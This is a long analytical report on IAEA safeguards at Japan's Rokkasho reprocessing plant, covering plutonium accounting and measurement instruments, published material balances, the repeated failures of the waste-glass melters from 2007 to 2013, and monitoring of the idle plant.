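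For the glass, the IAEA used chambers containing uranium-235, which respond mainly to slow neutrons, and one containing uranium-238, which responds only to fast ones. Water slows neutrons, so a canister of liquid would give a higher ratio of slow to fast neutrons than a canister of glass. Because of where the chambers were placed, their readings also showed whether the canister was full. The IAEA used cameras along the route to make sure that nobody presented the same canister twice.

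Low-level waste required more manual work. The IAEA measured crates containing curium automatically, but JNFL measured crates from the plutonium areas in groups and gave inspectors a list of each group. The inspectors then picked some crates at random to measure again. For drums from the powder line, inspectors wheeled in a gamma-ray detector and measured each chosen drum for about 15 minutes. They expected the detector to be sensitive enough to detect less than a gram of plutonium.

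Ehinger and Johnson call the measurements of tubes, glass and crates "semi-quantitative". That is acceptable if the waste contains little plutonium, but it would be a weakness if an operator tried to remove plutonium by hiding it in waste. The cameras and the random second measurements therefore matter as much as the counters.

### Calibrating the instruments with real plutonium

Once the plant had made plutonium, staff placed known amounts in the glove boxes, compared them with the readings of the 142 detectors and adjusted the calculation until the two agreed.

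*Results of Active Test of Uranium-Plutonium Co-denitration Facility at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* reports that the radiation instruments on the powder line performed as expected and that the test validated their use for accounting and safeguards. JNFL's own staff wrote the paper, and its summary gives no figures to support this. Ehinger and Johnson give percentage errors for only two systems in the plant, the gauges on the 12 most important tanks and the canister scale. Both systems measure volume or weight, so engineers can check them with water or standard masses, without any plutonium.

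| What inspectors measured | Error or sensitivity that Ehinger and Johnson give |
|---|---|
| Volume in the 12 most important tanks | ±0.05% |
| Weight of powder canisters | Better than ±0.042% |
| Drums from the powder line | Detection limit below 1 gram of plutonium |
| Empty fuel tubes, waste glass and crates | "Semi-quantitative" |
| Plutonium in glove boxes | Calibrated with known amounts, no error given |
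| Plutonium in finished canisters | "Quantitative", no error given |

The published accuracy is therefore strongest for the quantities that reveal the least about plutonium. The other instruments may have worked well, but outsiders have to take their validation largely on trust. The IAEA had reasons to keep some figures confidential, since an operator who knew a detector's exact error would know how much it might miss.

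Calibration also made the detectors dependent on the laboratory analysis used to establish how much plutonium was in the glove boxes. A consistent error in that analysis would have carried over into the calibration, and the detector readings would then have matched the laboratory results even though both were wrong. Inspectors could guard against this by sending some samples to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna, which worked independently of the site.

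### Comparing instruments, samples and declarations

JNFL declared its figures first, and inspectors then compared them with their own data. For a canister of powder, they checked that the declared number, weight and isotopes matched the readings, that the canister had arrived in the store, and that the glove-box detectors showed a corresponding fall. For a tank, they compared the declared transfer with the pressure record and with a sample if they had taken one. Anyone falsifying the account would have had to make readings from several unrelated instruments match it. Johnson and Ehinger say that inspectors' confidence in the declarations came from this front-to-back monitoring, which they call the "center piece" of safeguards at the plant.

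At the smaller Karlsruhe plant, inspectors had done something similar by hand, copying the movements in 25 tanks from paper chart recorders. They used the charts to resolve several discrepancies. Ehinger and Johnson thought the older plant was in some ways easier to inspect, because anyone could see from the charts what was happening there. Rokkasho produced far more data, but inspectors had to search a database to find the same information.

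The equipment saved labour, but the IAEA still had inspectors at Rokkasho around the clock. Ehinger and Johnson do not say how many worked each shift. Tokai, a plant with an eighth of Rokkasho's capacity, required one inspector on each of three shifts while it was running, and extra inspectors for the monthly inventory. Over a full year of operation, the shifts alone would take 1,095 inspector-days.

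Inspectors had to do some tasks in person. When JNFL had filled enough bottles with uranium powder, an inspector chose some at random, set up a scale and a portable detector, and watched staff return the bottles to the store. Inspectors also visited at short notice to check whether what they found matched the declared schedule. Reviewing camera pictures took a lot of time even with software, and Johnson and Ehinger concluded that the IAEA had installed too many cameras, including several in places where a simpler automatic sensor might have provided the same information.

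### Stops, repairs and unusual operations

Unusual behaviour was hard to identify during commissioning because JNFL was still changing its procedures and each step brought new fuel or new equipment. The monitoring software therefore had few good examples of normal operation, and many alarms must have had innocent causes. Inspectors could resolve them only by asking JNFL, checking other instruments or going to look.

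The first problems occurred in the laboratory, where a contract worker inhaled plutonium while handling a sample on 20 May 2006. On 24 June a second worker, in the next room, was found to have plutonium on the gloves, leg and nose. Neither worker had been wearing a mask. JNFL estimated the first worker's dose at a very small 0.014 millisieverts and said that the second had suffered no internal exposure, which Nuke Info Tokyo disputed. JNFL then spent the first month and a half of step 2 training its analysts and testing their accuracy.

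The incidents were about safety, but the same laboratory supplied the concentrations in JNFL's plutonium declarations. If its staff needed more training, that also raises some doubt about their results from step 1, when the plant processed roughly 250 kg of plutonium. Nuke Info Tokyo does not report any wrong plutonium figures, and the inspectors could compare JNFL's results with those from their own laboratory, but only for the samples they took.

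On 19 August 2006, a day after cutting resumed, something lodged in the shear and JNFL could not remove it by the usual method. JNFL had cut only six assemblies in step 2 when it restarted on 2 October, and it gave little explanation, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *First MOX Powder Produced at Rokkasho*. A jam at this point complicates inspectors' work because they can no longer count a partly cut assembly as an item and cannot measure its plutonium until it reaches a tank. Repair work also brings unfamiliar tools and movements in front of the cameras. In such a case, inspectors can use an unbroken video and radiation record to confirm that nothing left the cell.

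Testing stopped for longer in April 2007, when it emerged that somebody had covered up errors in the earthquake calculations for the shear and the fuel-handling equipment. Sawai reports in *Active Tests Recommence at Rokkasho* that JNFL finished strengthening both on 17 August and began step 4 two weeks later. The IAEA had surveyed the work area and covered it with cameras, so inspectors had to make sure that the new supports were the only changes. They also had to monitor solution that stood in tanks for months.

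Standing solution slowly loses water to the air that bubbles through it. In a hypothetical 5,000-litre tank, the level might fall by 1%, or 50 litres, during a stop. Evaporation would raise the density, because the same amount of plutonium would remain in less liquid, while drawing off 50 litres of solution would leave the density unchanged. Inspectors can distinguish the two if both the level and density readings are reliable, but a small theft topped up with acid would be harder to spot and might take a fresh sample to detect.

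Cleaning created a different problem for plutonium accounting. Staff rinse equipment with acid before repairs and return the rinse to the process because it contains a little plutonium. Inspectors have to avoid counting solution as new material when it passes through a tank a second time. Flushing a filter backwards can also move solids from one batch to another, making the first appear short and the second appear to have too much. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that future plants have fewer routes for returning material and make the remaining ones easy to see.

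During the stops, more of the plutonium was in places where JNFL and inspectors could measure it, so the inventories from these years were probably more accurate than they would have been at a plant that ran continuously.

### The published plutonium balances

JNFL's accounts recorded little missing plutonium in 2007 and 2008. The Cabinet Office published the 2007 account in September 2008, and the 2008 figures come from the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The Current Situation of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2009).

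| Plutonium (kg) | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 737 | 2,610 |
| Separated from fuel | 1,880 | 997 |
| Shipped out | 0 | 0 |
| Moved to stored waste | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Lost through radioactive decay | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Discarded after measurement | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **1.3** | **0.5** |
| Closing stock | 2,612 | 3,604 |

JNFL found slightly less plutonium than its books showed. The difference was 0.07% of the plutonium separated in 2007 and 0.05% in 2008. Radioactive decay removed more than that, because plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14 years.

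The opening stock for 2008 is 2 kg lower than the closing stock for 2007 because JNFL corrected its reports to the IAEA after the first table was published. The correction was small compared with 2.6 tonnes, but it was probably larger than the 1.3 kg that had been unaccounted for, so a difference of a kilogram in these tables means little.

An honest operator with good instruments would produce a small remainder. The remainder alone does not show how large a loss the accounts could have revealed, because the tables give no measurement uncertainty. The results allow a rough test of the IAEA's 1% planning figure. If the true uncertainty had been 1% of the yearly flow, it would have been almost 19 kg in 2007 and 10 kg in 2008, and the chance of two remainders this small would have been about 1 in 450. The plant's measurement uncertainty was therefore probably well below 1% during the tests.

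Two numbers are too few to show how much better the measurements were. Inspectors could have detected a loss of 8 kg in 2007 with the usual confidence only if the uncertainty was no more than about 0.13% of the plutonium separated. The published remainders are consistent with that uncertainty, but also with one of 0.5%, at which inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 31 kg or more. The tables are also based on JNFL's own declarations.

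Tokai's balance for the same year shows how misleading a single figure can be. That plant separated 111 kg in 2007 but ended the year with 5.3 kg more plutonium than its books showed. The Cabinet Office explained that 4.4 kg of this was in old solid waste, which improved technology had made it possible to measure for the first time. That part of the discrepancy had therefore arisen without anyone adding or removing plutonium.

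The IAEA publishes its conclusions by country, not by individual plant. For each year from 2006 to 2008, it concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities. These conclusions cover Rokkasho, but they are based on information from the whole country and include no separate assessment of how well the plant's monitors worked.

### How far the tests resembled full operation

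After the jam in 2006, JNFL at times cut 4.8 tonnes of fuel a day, the highest rate it expected in commercial operation. At the average yield, that rate sends about 39 kg of plutonium a day, or almost five significant quantities, into the process. The monitors at the shear and input tank therefore operated while fuel was being cut at full speed, at least briefly.

The safeguards never operated through a full year at full capacity. In 2007, the busiest year, the plant separated only 28% of the 6.6 tonnes of plutonium expected annually at full capacity. It ran for roughly seven months, averaging about 270 kg a month, half the planned rate. Several monitoring difficulties grow with the total amount processed rather than the daily rate. Systematic errors add up over more batches, deposits build up in pipes and glove boxes, and inspectors have more pictures and alarms to review. At full capacity,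 about 180 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant between ten-day checks.

| Matter | Evidence from the tests | Projected for 800 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of cutting | Worked with up to 4.8 tonnes a day for short periods | The same rate for most of the year |
| Plutonium balance | 1.3 kg unaccounted for after separating 1,880 kg | Balance on about 6,600 kg |
| Powder line | 3,329 kg of plutonium made into powder in about two years | About twice as much every year |
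| Waste glass | Short trial with real waste | Continuous production |
| Inspectors' workload | Tests with long stops | Few long pauses to catch up |

People expected this gap to close quickly. The *Utilization Plan for Plutonium Recovered at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, from Japan's Federation of Electric Power Companies in March 2008, assumed that the plant would process 395 tonnes in the year from April, yielding about 3.4 tonnes of plutonium. The plant separated less than a third of that amount of plutonium in calendar 2008, then stopped because of problems with the glass melter.

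The next few years of operation would not close the gap either. Under the provisional plan of December 2024, JNFL's busiest year of the first three would be fiscal 2028, with 170 tonnes of fuel. That would yield about 1.4 tonnes of plutonium, less than the plant separated in 2007.

### Whether a plant this large can be safeguarded

Shirley Johnson and Michael Ehinger, who wrote the fullest public accounts of safeguards at Rokkasho, had both helped to create those safeguards. According to Cohen's *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, Johnson had worked as a plutonium chemist in the United States before joining the IAEA. Johnson was lead author of a 1997 paper on developing the safeguards approach for the plant, and Ehinger was lead author of a 2004 paper on solution monitoring there. Both wrote from first-hand knowledge, but they were also assessing their own work.

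They nevertheless acknowledge its faults. Their main lesson is that the operator, the state and the IAEA should agree on safeguards while a plant is still being designed. JNFL gave the IAEA design information early, but the Agency did not yet know what it needed. By the time it did, JNFL's contracts made changes very difficult. They argue that future plants should have windows or cameras in the important cells, less pipework, and instruments that measure concentration inside the tank so that inspectors depend less on slow sampling. Their overall judgement is favourable but cautious. In 2009 and 2010, after the last fuel had gone through the shear, they still wrote of the "anticipated success" of safeguards at the plant.

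The main public criticism came from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), the group that publishes Nuke Info Tokyo. CNIC's *Data* page for 2005 accepted that the amount of plutonium unaccounted for at Japanese plants was very low, but said the figure indicated the limits of accounting. Johnson and Ehinger acknowledge the same limits, so the two sides barely disagree on this point.

They disagree about what the additional monitoring is worth. Johnson and Ehinger argue that cameras, tank records and samples together provide the assurance that accounting cannot. This is plausible, because a thief would have to defeat many instruments at once, and the tests showed that the instruments could follow material through the plant. But they do not estimate the probability that the system would catch someone removing 8 kg of plutonium over a year. Inspectors can at least calculate what a material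 balance would miss. The case for process monitoring depends more on judgement, and a period in which nobody tried to steal plutonium cannot test it. Trials in which staff secretly simulate a diversion would be better evidence.

CNIC also objected to the claim that mixing plutonium with uranium made the powder safe from misuse. JNFL had cited this process and the IAEA's safeguards in calling the plant a "most suitable example" of peaceful nuclear use. Nuke Info Tokyo replied that the IAEA classes MOX as direct-use material, which can be made into a weapon without further irradiation or enrichment. The newsletter estimated that the plant would produce enough plutonium for 1,000 weapons a year. Using the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, the figure is about 825. CNIC is right about the classification, and the IAEA's goal of detecting a diversion of separated plutonium within one month reflects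 the same concern.

Part of the dispute is about policy rather than instruments. Nuke Info Tokyo saw the plant as a bad precedent because it counted Rokkasho as the first industrial-scale reprocessing plant outside the treaty's recognised nuclear weapon states. It did not believe that Japan had a weapons programme or would start one in the foreseeable future. Better monitoring would make a diversion easier to detect, but it could not stop a government that had decided to keep its plutonium and accept the consequences. Rokkasho can therefore be regarded as adequately safeguarded if early warning is enough, but no detector will satisfy someone who wants the material to be unavailable.

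CNIC objected to the tests mostly on grounds of safety and openness. After steps 1 and 2, JNFL had to submit a report and wait for national and local authorities to assess it. From step 3 it could continue on its own judgement, although it had yet to process most of the fuel, including the more radioactive fuel. The pauses were not safeguards checks, and IAEA inspection continued without them. But outsiders had regularly learned through them what had happened at the plant, and they learned less after 2006.

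Pressure from CNIC seems to have helped restore detail to Japan's plutonium figures. In 2008 the government began rounding the country's overseas stocks to the nearest 100 kg. Ban demanded an explanation in *Japanese Inventory of Separated Plutonium*, and the next year's report gave kilograms again. Several years after the tests, the IAEA, the state and JNFL were still working to make JNFL's measurements more transparent to inspectors. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2014), an IAEA symposium presentation, describes a review of JNFL's laboratory with that aim.

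Ban also warned, in *Japanese Inventory of Separated Plutonium* (2008), that a large quantity of the powder already in store at Rokkasho was likely to remain there for some time, because the neighbouring fuel factory would not open before 2015. CNIC's *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025) still lists 3,602 kg at Rokkasho, only 2 kg less than at the end of 2008.

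## Why the waste-glass process failed, 2007 to 2013

By October 2008 JNFL had cut all the fuel for the active test and separated 3.6 tonnes of plutonium, but it could not reliably turn the leftover acid into glass. All three vitrification runs in 2007 and 2008 failed. JNFL then spent more than three years finding the causes and repairing the equipment, and did not report success on both furnaces until May 2013.

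The main process at Rokkasho is French, but JNFL chose to make the glass in an enlarged version of a Japanese furnace developed at Tokai. French plants, which had made more than 18,000 canisters by 2013, first dry the waste to a powder and then melt it with glass in a metal crucible. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2008) reports that such a crucible lasts six months to a year and is hard to enlarge. The Japanese furnace dries and melts the waste in one vessel, and its designers expected it to last about five years.

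### How the melter works

Rokkasho has two of these furnaces, melters A and B. Each measures about 3 metres in every direction and is lined with heat-resistant brick. *Development for advanced melter in Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Kanehira, 2017), a JNFL engineer's account, describes the process. Liquid waste and glass beads enter at the top and form a crust on the molten glass. In this crust the water boils away and the waste turns into oxides, which mix into the glass below at up to about 1,200°C. In each pour, called a batch, operators then drain about 400 kg of glass through a nozzle in the bottom into a steel canister.

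Molten glass conducts electricity, so two main electrodes can heat it by passing a current through it. Electric heaters in the ceiling add heat from above. Before a pour, operators also run a current between the main electrodes and an electrode at the bottom, which softens the glass near the outlet. During the pour, a high-frequency coil heats the nozzle. The heat from a current depends on how strongly the material resists it:

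**heat = current² × resistance**

Each melter is designed to take in 70 litres of liquid waste an hour. In 2018 the Japanese government estimated that 223 cubic metres of the waste would make about 430 canisters, or some 520 litres each. At the design rate, feeding in enough waste for one canister therefore takes about seven and a half hours.

The melters stand in a shielded cell that nobody can enter. Operators have to do all maintenance with cranes and remote-controlled arms, so a repair that would take hours on an ordinary glass furnace can take months.

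### How settled metal blocks the pour

Spent fuel contains ruthenium, rhodium and palladium, which belong to the platinum group of metals. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant Problems with the Production of Glass Canisters* lists about 4 kg of them in a typical tonne of fuel, which it equates with the waste in one canister. They would make up only about 1% of the glass. But they hardly dissolve in it, they make it thicker, and they conduct electricity well, as JNFL explained to the economy ministry. These properties lead to a blockage in several steps:

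1. Particles of the metals and their oxides are denser than glass, so they sink and collect on the sloping floor of the melter.
2. The current flows through this metal-rich layer instead of the surrounding glass. Resistance falls, and the glass at the bottom receives less heat.
3. The cooler glass thickens and pours slowly.
4. The weak stream can bend instead of falling straight. It may then stick to the parts below the nozzle and build up until it closes the outlet.
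5. A slower pour probably carries less metal out, which leaves more behind for the next batch.

In an invented example of the second step, a current of 200 amperes through a resistance of 0.1 ohm produces 4 kilowatts of heat. If settled metal lowers the resistance to 0.05 ohm, the same current produces only 2 kilowatts.

JNFL can slow the settling by keeping the bottom of the melter cooler than the top, because cooler glass is thicker and particles sink through it more slowly. But it then has to warm the bottom before every pour, and the settled metal makes that harder.

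The size of the melter adds to the problem. According to *ガラス固化技術開発施設（TVF）における洗浄運転の実施可否等について* (2022), by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the Tokai plant, Rokkasho's melter holds more than five times as much glass as Tokai's but pours a similar amount, 400 kg compared with 300 kg. In July 2008 melter A held about eleven canisters' worth of glass, so a single pour would have removed about 9% of it, compared with roughly a third at Tokai. Metal therefore stays in the Rokkasho melter much longer and has more time to settle.

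JNFL's main remedy is a "rinsing run", in which it feeds the melter simulated waste without platinum-group metals. If each batch of real waste brought in 4 kg of these metals and each pour carried out 3 kg, 15 kg would collect in the melter after 15 batches. During rinsing, the pours keep removing metal and no more is added. Rinsing also produces extra canisters that contain little or no new waste.

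Sakai, Weisenburger and colleagues (2024) examined the operating data and gave more weight to "yellow phase" than to metal sludge. Yellow phase consists of salts that molybdenum and sulphur in the waste can form, and it does not mix with the glass. They concluded that these salts may clog the nozzle before much sludge has built up. JNFL had also found a runny, molybdenum-rich fluid in the first run and blamed it on a crust that was too thin or unstable. These explanations are reasonably consistent, since both the salts and the sludge cause more trouble when operators cannot control the temperature and the crust.

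### The runs of 2007 and 2008

| Run with real waste | Melter | Glass made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November to 27 December 2007 | A | 60 canisters | Pouring became too slow |
| 2 July 2008 | A | No full canister | Outlet blocked within half a day |
| From 10 October 2008 | A | About 15 batches, then 5 with undissolved residue | Stirring rod bent, ceiling brick broken |
| November 2012 to January 2013 | B | 30 canisters | JNFL reported success |
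| May 2013 | A | 25 canisters | JNFL reported success |

JNFL poured the first canister on 5 November 2007, and World Nuclear News reported at the time that the plant could begin full operation the following February. JNFL filled 60 canisters in less than two months, but in the second half of the run it could not keep the melter hot enough, and the glass took three times as long as normal to flow out. JNFL stopped on 27 December, according to 美浜の会 (2025), an Osaka group that campaigns against three nuclear power plants.

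JNFL reported on the causes two months later, but the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency rejected the report because it did not explain how JNFL would keep the melter stable. JNFL supplied the details in June 2008. It planned to add simulated waste to the real liquid to get a better crust, feed the melter faster and adjust the electric power. It also set a threshold so that rinsing would start before the metals had much effect. If rinsing failed, operators would stir the bottom with a rod, and as a last resort they would empty the melter.

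The next run began at noon on 2 July 2008. At 21:11 operators tried to pour, and the flow stopped at once. They raised the heater setting and tried again, but at 23:11 an alarm shut the system down. Nuke Info Tokyo reported that only a few hundred grams of glass had reached the canister. JNFL later concluded that the nozzle had been too cool. A bent stream of thick glass had touched deposits at the lower end of the heating coil and built up until it closed the outlet. JNFL heated the nozzle more, monitored its temperature, and pointed a camera at the stream so operators could stop a pour when the stream bent.

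These changes seem to have helped. From 10 October JNFL poured about 15 batches steadily, dealt with bent streams, and carried out a successful rinsing run. On 23 October it began adding waste that contained undissolved residue, the fine solids left when acid dissolves spent fuel. Much of this residue is an alloy of platinum-group metals. The melter reached the threshold for rinsing again after only five batches, and neither rinsing nor stirring had enough effect.

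Then the stirring rod stuck in the melter. In December a camera showed that the rod had bent, by 90 degrees according to Nuke Info Tokyo. On 22 December, while examining the inside more closely, JNFL found that a piece of brick weighing about 6 kg had broken off the ceiling. JNFL later concluded that a heater in the ceiling had earlier cooled too quickly, and that the resulting stress had cracked the brick. The broken brick may therefore have had little to do with the platinum-group metals, but JNFL could not restart the melter until it had dealt with both.

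By November 2008, a year after the first pour, the plant had made 104 canisters in about ten weeks of operation, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. The first run and the 20 batches of October account for 80 of them, and most of the other 24 probably came from rinsing.

### The leak of January 2009

JNFL had removed equipment from the melter for maintenance and bolted metal plates over the open ends of two waste pipes. It did not expect liquid to reach the plates, so it reused a metal gasket. JNFL later used its tank and pressure records to work out what had happened.

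On 9 January 2009 the air flow in a transfer pipe rose from its usual 20 litres an hour to about 65. JNFL never established why, although it suspected that a worker had brushed against a valve or that debris had come loose. The extra air lifted high-level waste out of a feed tank and up to one of the plates, where it dripped out at about 12 millilitres a minute. The tank's level reading always fluctuated, so staff did not notice the fall until 12 January.

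At first the liquid evaporated on a steel tray 8 metres below the pipe and did not reach the gauge that should have revealed a leak. On 15 January a pressure disturbance raised the flow to about 92 millilitres a minute, and some of the liquid reached the gauge. Staff assumed this was harmless water from a seal. When alarms sounded over the next few days, they suspected a clogged instrument line. A sample finally showed on 21 January that the liquid was highly radioactive, and staff then saw the drip on camera.

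About 150 litres had leaked into the cell, and staff recovered only 16 litres from the collecting pot. JNFL reported no effect on people or the environment. The same joint dripped again on 1 February, after staff had tightened its bolts.

The leak also shows how a slow loss can go unnoticed even when a gauge records it. The tank lost about 17 litres a day for six days. JNFL was already recording the level regularly, but after the leak it told staff to watch long-term trends too, in tanks of both plutonium concentrate and high-level waste. IAEA inspectors use solution-monitoring software to look for the same kind of slow change, but they would also have to decide whether such a loss was an accident.

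On 30 January JNFL moved the plant's completion from February to August 2009.

### Why trials without radioactive waste gave too little warning

Before the active test, engineers ran a full-size melter on simulated waste, which uses non-radioactive elements to imitate the chemistry of the real liquid. Sakai and colleagues found that the operating rules from these trials were inadequate for the real melter.

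Real waste differed from simulated waste in several ways. It varied from one tank to another, and JNFL admitted in 2013 that it had not understood the waste's properties well enough or set suitable operating limits. The undissolved residue that overwhelmed the melter in October 2008 came only from real fuel. Opponents of the plant object to JNFL's plan to use simulated waste in its coming safety inspection of the melters. They point out that radioactive waste produces its own heat, which can warm the bottom of the melter and let more metal settle.

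The shape of the metal particles may matter too. Enokida and Sawada (2012), in *Ruthenium Behavior at Phase Separation of Borosilicate Glass*, note that researchers had confirmed needle-shaped crystals of ruthenium oxide at the bottom of the Rokkasho melter. In experiments at Nagoya University, they obtained needles when the ruthenium entered the glass through a reactive salt, and used ready-made oxide powder when they wanted grains. Simulated waste with the right amount of ruthenium could therefore still produce particles of the wrong shape. Particle shape cannot be the whole explanation, because engineers found the same needles at a German plant without any significant build-up of metal.

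Settled metals had already damaged an electrode in the Tokai melter in 2002, and engineers changed the next melter's design as a result. The French paper *Incorporation of Noble Metals in High-Level Waste Borosilicate Glass*, by Labe, Hollebecque and colleagues, reports that every plant of this kind has had operating trouble related to these metals. But experience at Tokai gave a misleading impression of how bad the trouble would be at Rokkasho. By 2022 Tokai's operator had made 329 canisters there without a marked slowdown in pouring, even when the usual indicators showed that metal had built up. In the much larger Rokkasho melter, pouring slowed after 60 canisters or fewer.

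Michiaki Furukawa, a nuclear chemist on CNIC's board, blamed poor communication with Tokai and too few tests. He thought repeated trials with simulated waste during the uranium test might have prevented the failures. That is plausible only if the trials had used harsher mixtures, since more runs under the old assumptions would probably have been just as falsely reassuring.

JNFL eventually learned a great deal from simulated waste. It used the full-size copy of the melter at Tokai to look for causes from November 2009 to March 2010, and compared the copy's behaviour with the real melter's from July to October 2010. The government accepted the resulting operating conditions in November 2010. Once engineers had data from the real melter, they could reproduce the build-up of metal in the copy. JNFL then added thermometers to the Rokkasho melters to measure the temperature inside better, and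 sent operators to practise on the copy.

### The trials that JNFL reported as successful

The March 2011 earthquake delayed the restart further. When JNFL checked melter B in January 2012, pieces of brick blocked its nozzle. Preliminary tests followed from June to August.

JNFL then made 30 canisters of glass from real waste in melter B between 19 November 2012 and 3 January 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Trial operation of Rokkasho furnace* (2013). It used five to check how electric power affected the glass temperature and 20 to check that it could hold the right temperatures. From 31 December it ran the melter at the full 70 litres an hour. Melter A produced another 25 canisters in May 2013, and World Nuclear News' *Rokkasho steps forward* described this as proving the vitrification lines.

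That October, JNFL told Japan's Atomic Energy Commission that it had overcome the technical problems and finished its own tests with the most difficult waste it expected in commercial operation. It also wanted to try a wider range of waste and raise the amount gradually, which suggests that it did not consider the melters ready for every condition.

美浜の会 disputes that the trials succeeded. It cites JNFL's own charts for melter A, which show that as the run went on, the bottom took longer to heat and the electrical resistance fell. Both are signs of settled metal, and neither measure recovered after JNFL rinsed the melter. The Tokai operator's report may explain why. Rinsing removes metal from around the outlet, but at Tokai it was not expected to remove metal stuck to the sloping floor.

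美浜の会 also says the brickwork was getting worse. Before the active test, cracks in the bricks that touch the glass in melter B totalled 29.8 metres. Inspectors found another 2.36 metres of new or longer cracks after the blockage of January 2012, and 2.60 metres after the trial that winter, during which something that looked like a piece of brick blocked the nozzle again.

The trials show that JNFL could run each melter for several weeks and reach the design rate, but they are much weaker evidence that it could run one for months. JNFL told the NRA in April 2026 that it had made 80 canisters in this period without trouble, but only 55 of them came from high-level waste. By the government's conversion, those 55 used about 28 cubic metres of liquid waste, and eight times as much remained in the tanks.

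JNFL's plans suggest a weakness in the present melter design. The company has developed a melter with a steeper, cone-shaped floor and extra heating at the bottom. Kanehira reports that in tests with simulated waste, the flow reached 50 kg an hour within a few minutes of the start of each pour, and JNFL made 40 batches in a row without rinsing. JNFL uses the time needed to reach 50 kg an hour to decide when the present melters need rinsing. JAEA's *Development of a Glass Melter as a Countermeasure for Platinum Group Metal* (2025) describes how engineers at Tokai have also chosen a cone-shaped floor for their next melter. The new Rokkasho design is promising, but the evidence for it comes from tests with simulated waste, which gave too little warning of problems before 2007.

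### Why a waste problem stopped the whole plant

The immediate obstacle was official approval, because the government required stable glass production before it would accept the active test as complete. Both melters had to pass before commercial operation could begin. The plant did not run out of space for liquid waste. JNFL's tanks can hold 680 cubic metres and are about one third full.

Storage space would have become a problem soon afterwards. The tests processed 425 tonnes of fuel and left at least 0.54 cubic metres of liquid waste per tonne, even after JNFL had turned some of the waste into glass. At that rate, about 840 more tonnes of fuel would have filled the free space, which is roughly a year's work at full capacity. High-level liquid waste also needs constant cooling and a steady flow of air to remove the hydrogen it produces. If JNFL had kept cutting up fuel without working melters,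 it would have added to its most dangerous stock with no proven way to reduce it.

After the May 2013 trial, the melters' last run with real waste, JNFL considered that only the government's inspection remained, which for the melters meant confirming how much waste they could process. But the NRA had decided to wait until its new safety standards took effect that December. It never reviewed JNFL's July 2013 report on the trials, because JNFL did not apply for its revised licence until January 2014.

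### Plutonium in the remaining liquid

At the end of March 2026, JNFL still had 229 cubic metres of high-level liquid waste, enough for about 442 canisters. The waste contains the small amount of plutonium that the separation process did not recover.

The IAEA can stop tracking nuclear material only if the material has been consumed, diluted until it has no relevant nuclear use, or made "practicably irrecoverable", according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.28 Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018). Plutonium in solid glass can meet the last condition, but plutonium in liquid waste generally cannot, because a plant that separates plutonium from acid has most of the equipment needed to do so again. For waste, the IAEA must also approve how the operator handles it and check the plutonium concentration. Safeguards on the 229 cubic metres of liquid waste therefore continue until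 JNFL turns it into glass and inspectors measure the glass.

At Tokai, for example, the operator records liquid waste as "retained waste" when it enters the storage tanks, according to *The Effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process* (Kato, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023). When the waste goes to the melter, its plutonium returns to the plant's active inventory. Once the plutonium is in glass, the operator records it as a "measured discard". Specialists from Tokai and Los Alamos built a neutron counter for this final measurement, described in *The Development of Vitrified Waste Coincidence Counter* (Nakatani, Yoshioka and colleagues). Like the instruments at Rokkasho, it relies on curium.

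The waste at Rokkasho probably contains little plutonium. JNFL's published balances show 1.4 kg of plutonium moved to stored waste in 2007 and 2008, and about 0.2 kg discarded after measurement in 2007. If all of that 0.2 kg was in that year's 60 canisters, each held about 3 grams, and 442 similar canisters would hold about 1.5 kg. Both estimates are rough and the first leaves out 2006, but they suggest a total well below the significant quantity of 8 kg.

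Undissolved solids make the true figure less certain. The unmeasured fuel particles at Karlsruhe, for example, ended up in the high-level waste. Ehinger and Johnson say such solids contain very small amounts of plutonium, but these are almost impossible to quantify. Particles can also settle in a storage tank, so a sample of the liquid may miss them.

Even a waste tank with little plutonium needs monitoring, because someone could add more. Tokai's operator did this openly in 2023 while clearing out its closed plant. It sent leftover plutonium solution to the waste tanks instead of turning it into powder, and after discussions with the IAEA and the NRA, it assigned a new tank for measuring the solution on the way. An undeclared transfer of this kind could hide plutonium. Inspectors at Rokkasho cannot simply check that the volume in the waste tanks is unchanged, because it rose from 223 cubic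 metres in 2018 to 229 in 2026 although JNFL cut no fuel. Added acid or rinse liquid could explain an increase of that size.

Delay also affects the eventual measurement of plutonium in the glass. Curium-244 has a half-life of about 18 years, so waste from early 2008 had lost about half of it by 2026, while most of the plutonium remained. An inspector who used the 2008 plutonium-to-curium ratio now would calculate about half the plutonium actually present. Inspectors can correct for this by calculation or take a new sample, but they need a reliable record of when each batch of waste was produced and how JNFL has mixed the batches since.

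Rinsing and dilution produce extra glass, which gives inspectors more canisters to identify and measure. In April 2026, JNFL had 346 canisters from the tests. The 442 still to come would bring the total to nearly 800 for 425 tonnes of fuel, whereas Furukawa equated the waste from one tonne with a single canister.

Plutonium and uranium solutions from the active test also stayed in tanks, because the plant never resumed the continuous operation that would have turned them into powder. JNFL plans to treat them along with the liquid waste, although the NRA's chairman objects to processing the waste before the plant is completed. One melter running nonstop at its full design rate would take about four and a half months to process all 229 cubic metres of waste. Opponents of the plant expect it to take seven to eight months.

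## Monitoring an idle plant with ageing instruments, 2008 to 2026

When JNFL stopped cutting fuel in October 2008, the inspectors' task changed from measuring a flow of plutonium to showing that fuel, powder and solution stayed where they were. This is easier in most ways, because almost any movement in an idle plant is unexpected. But inspectors depend even more on unbroken records, and the equipment that makes them is ageing. In January 2023 the lights failed in a room between the storage pools and the shear, and the IAEA's cameras there recorded only darkness for two hours.

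### What remains in the plant

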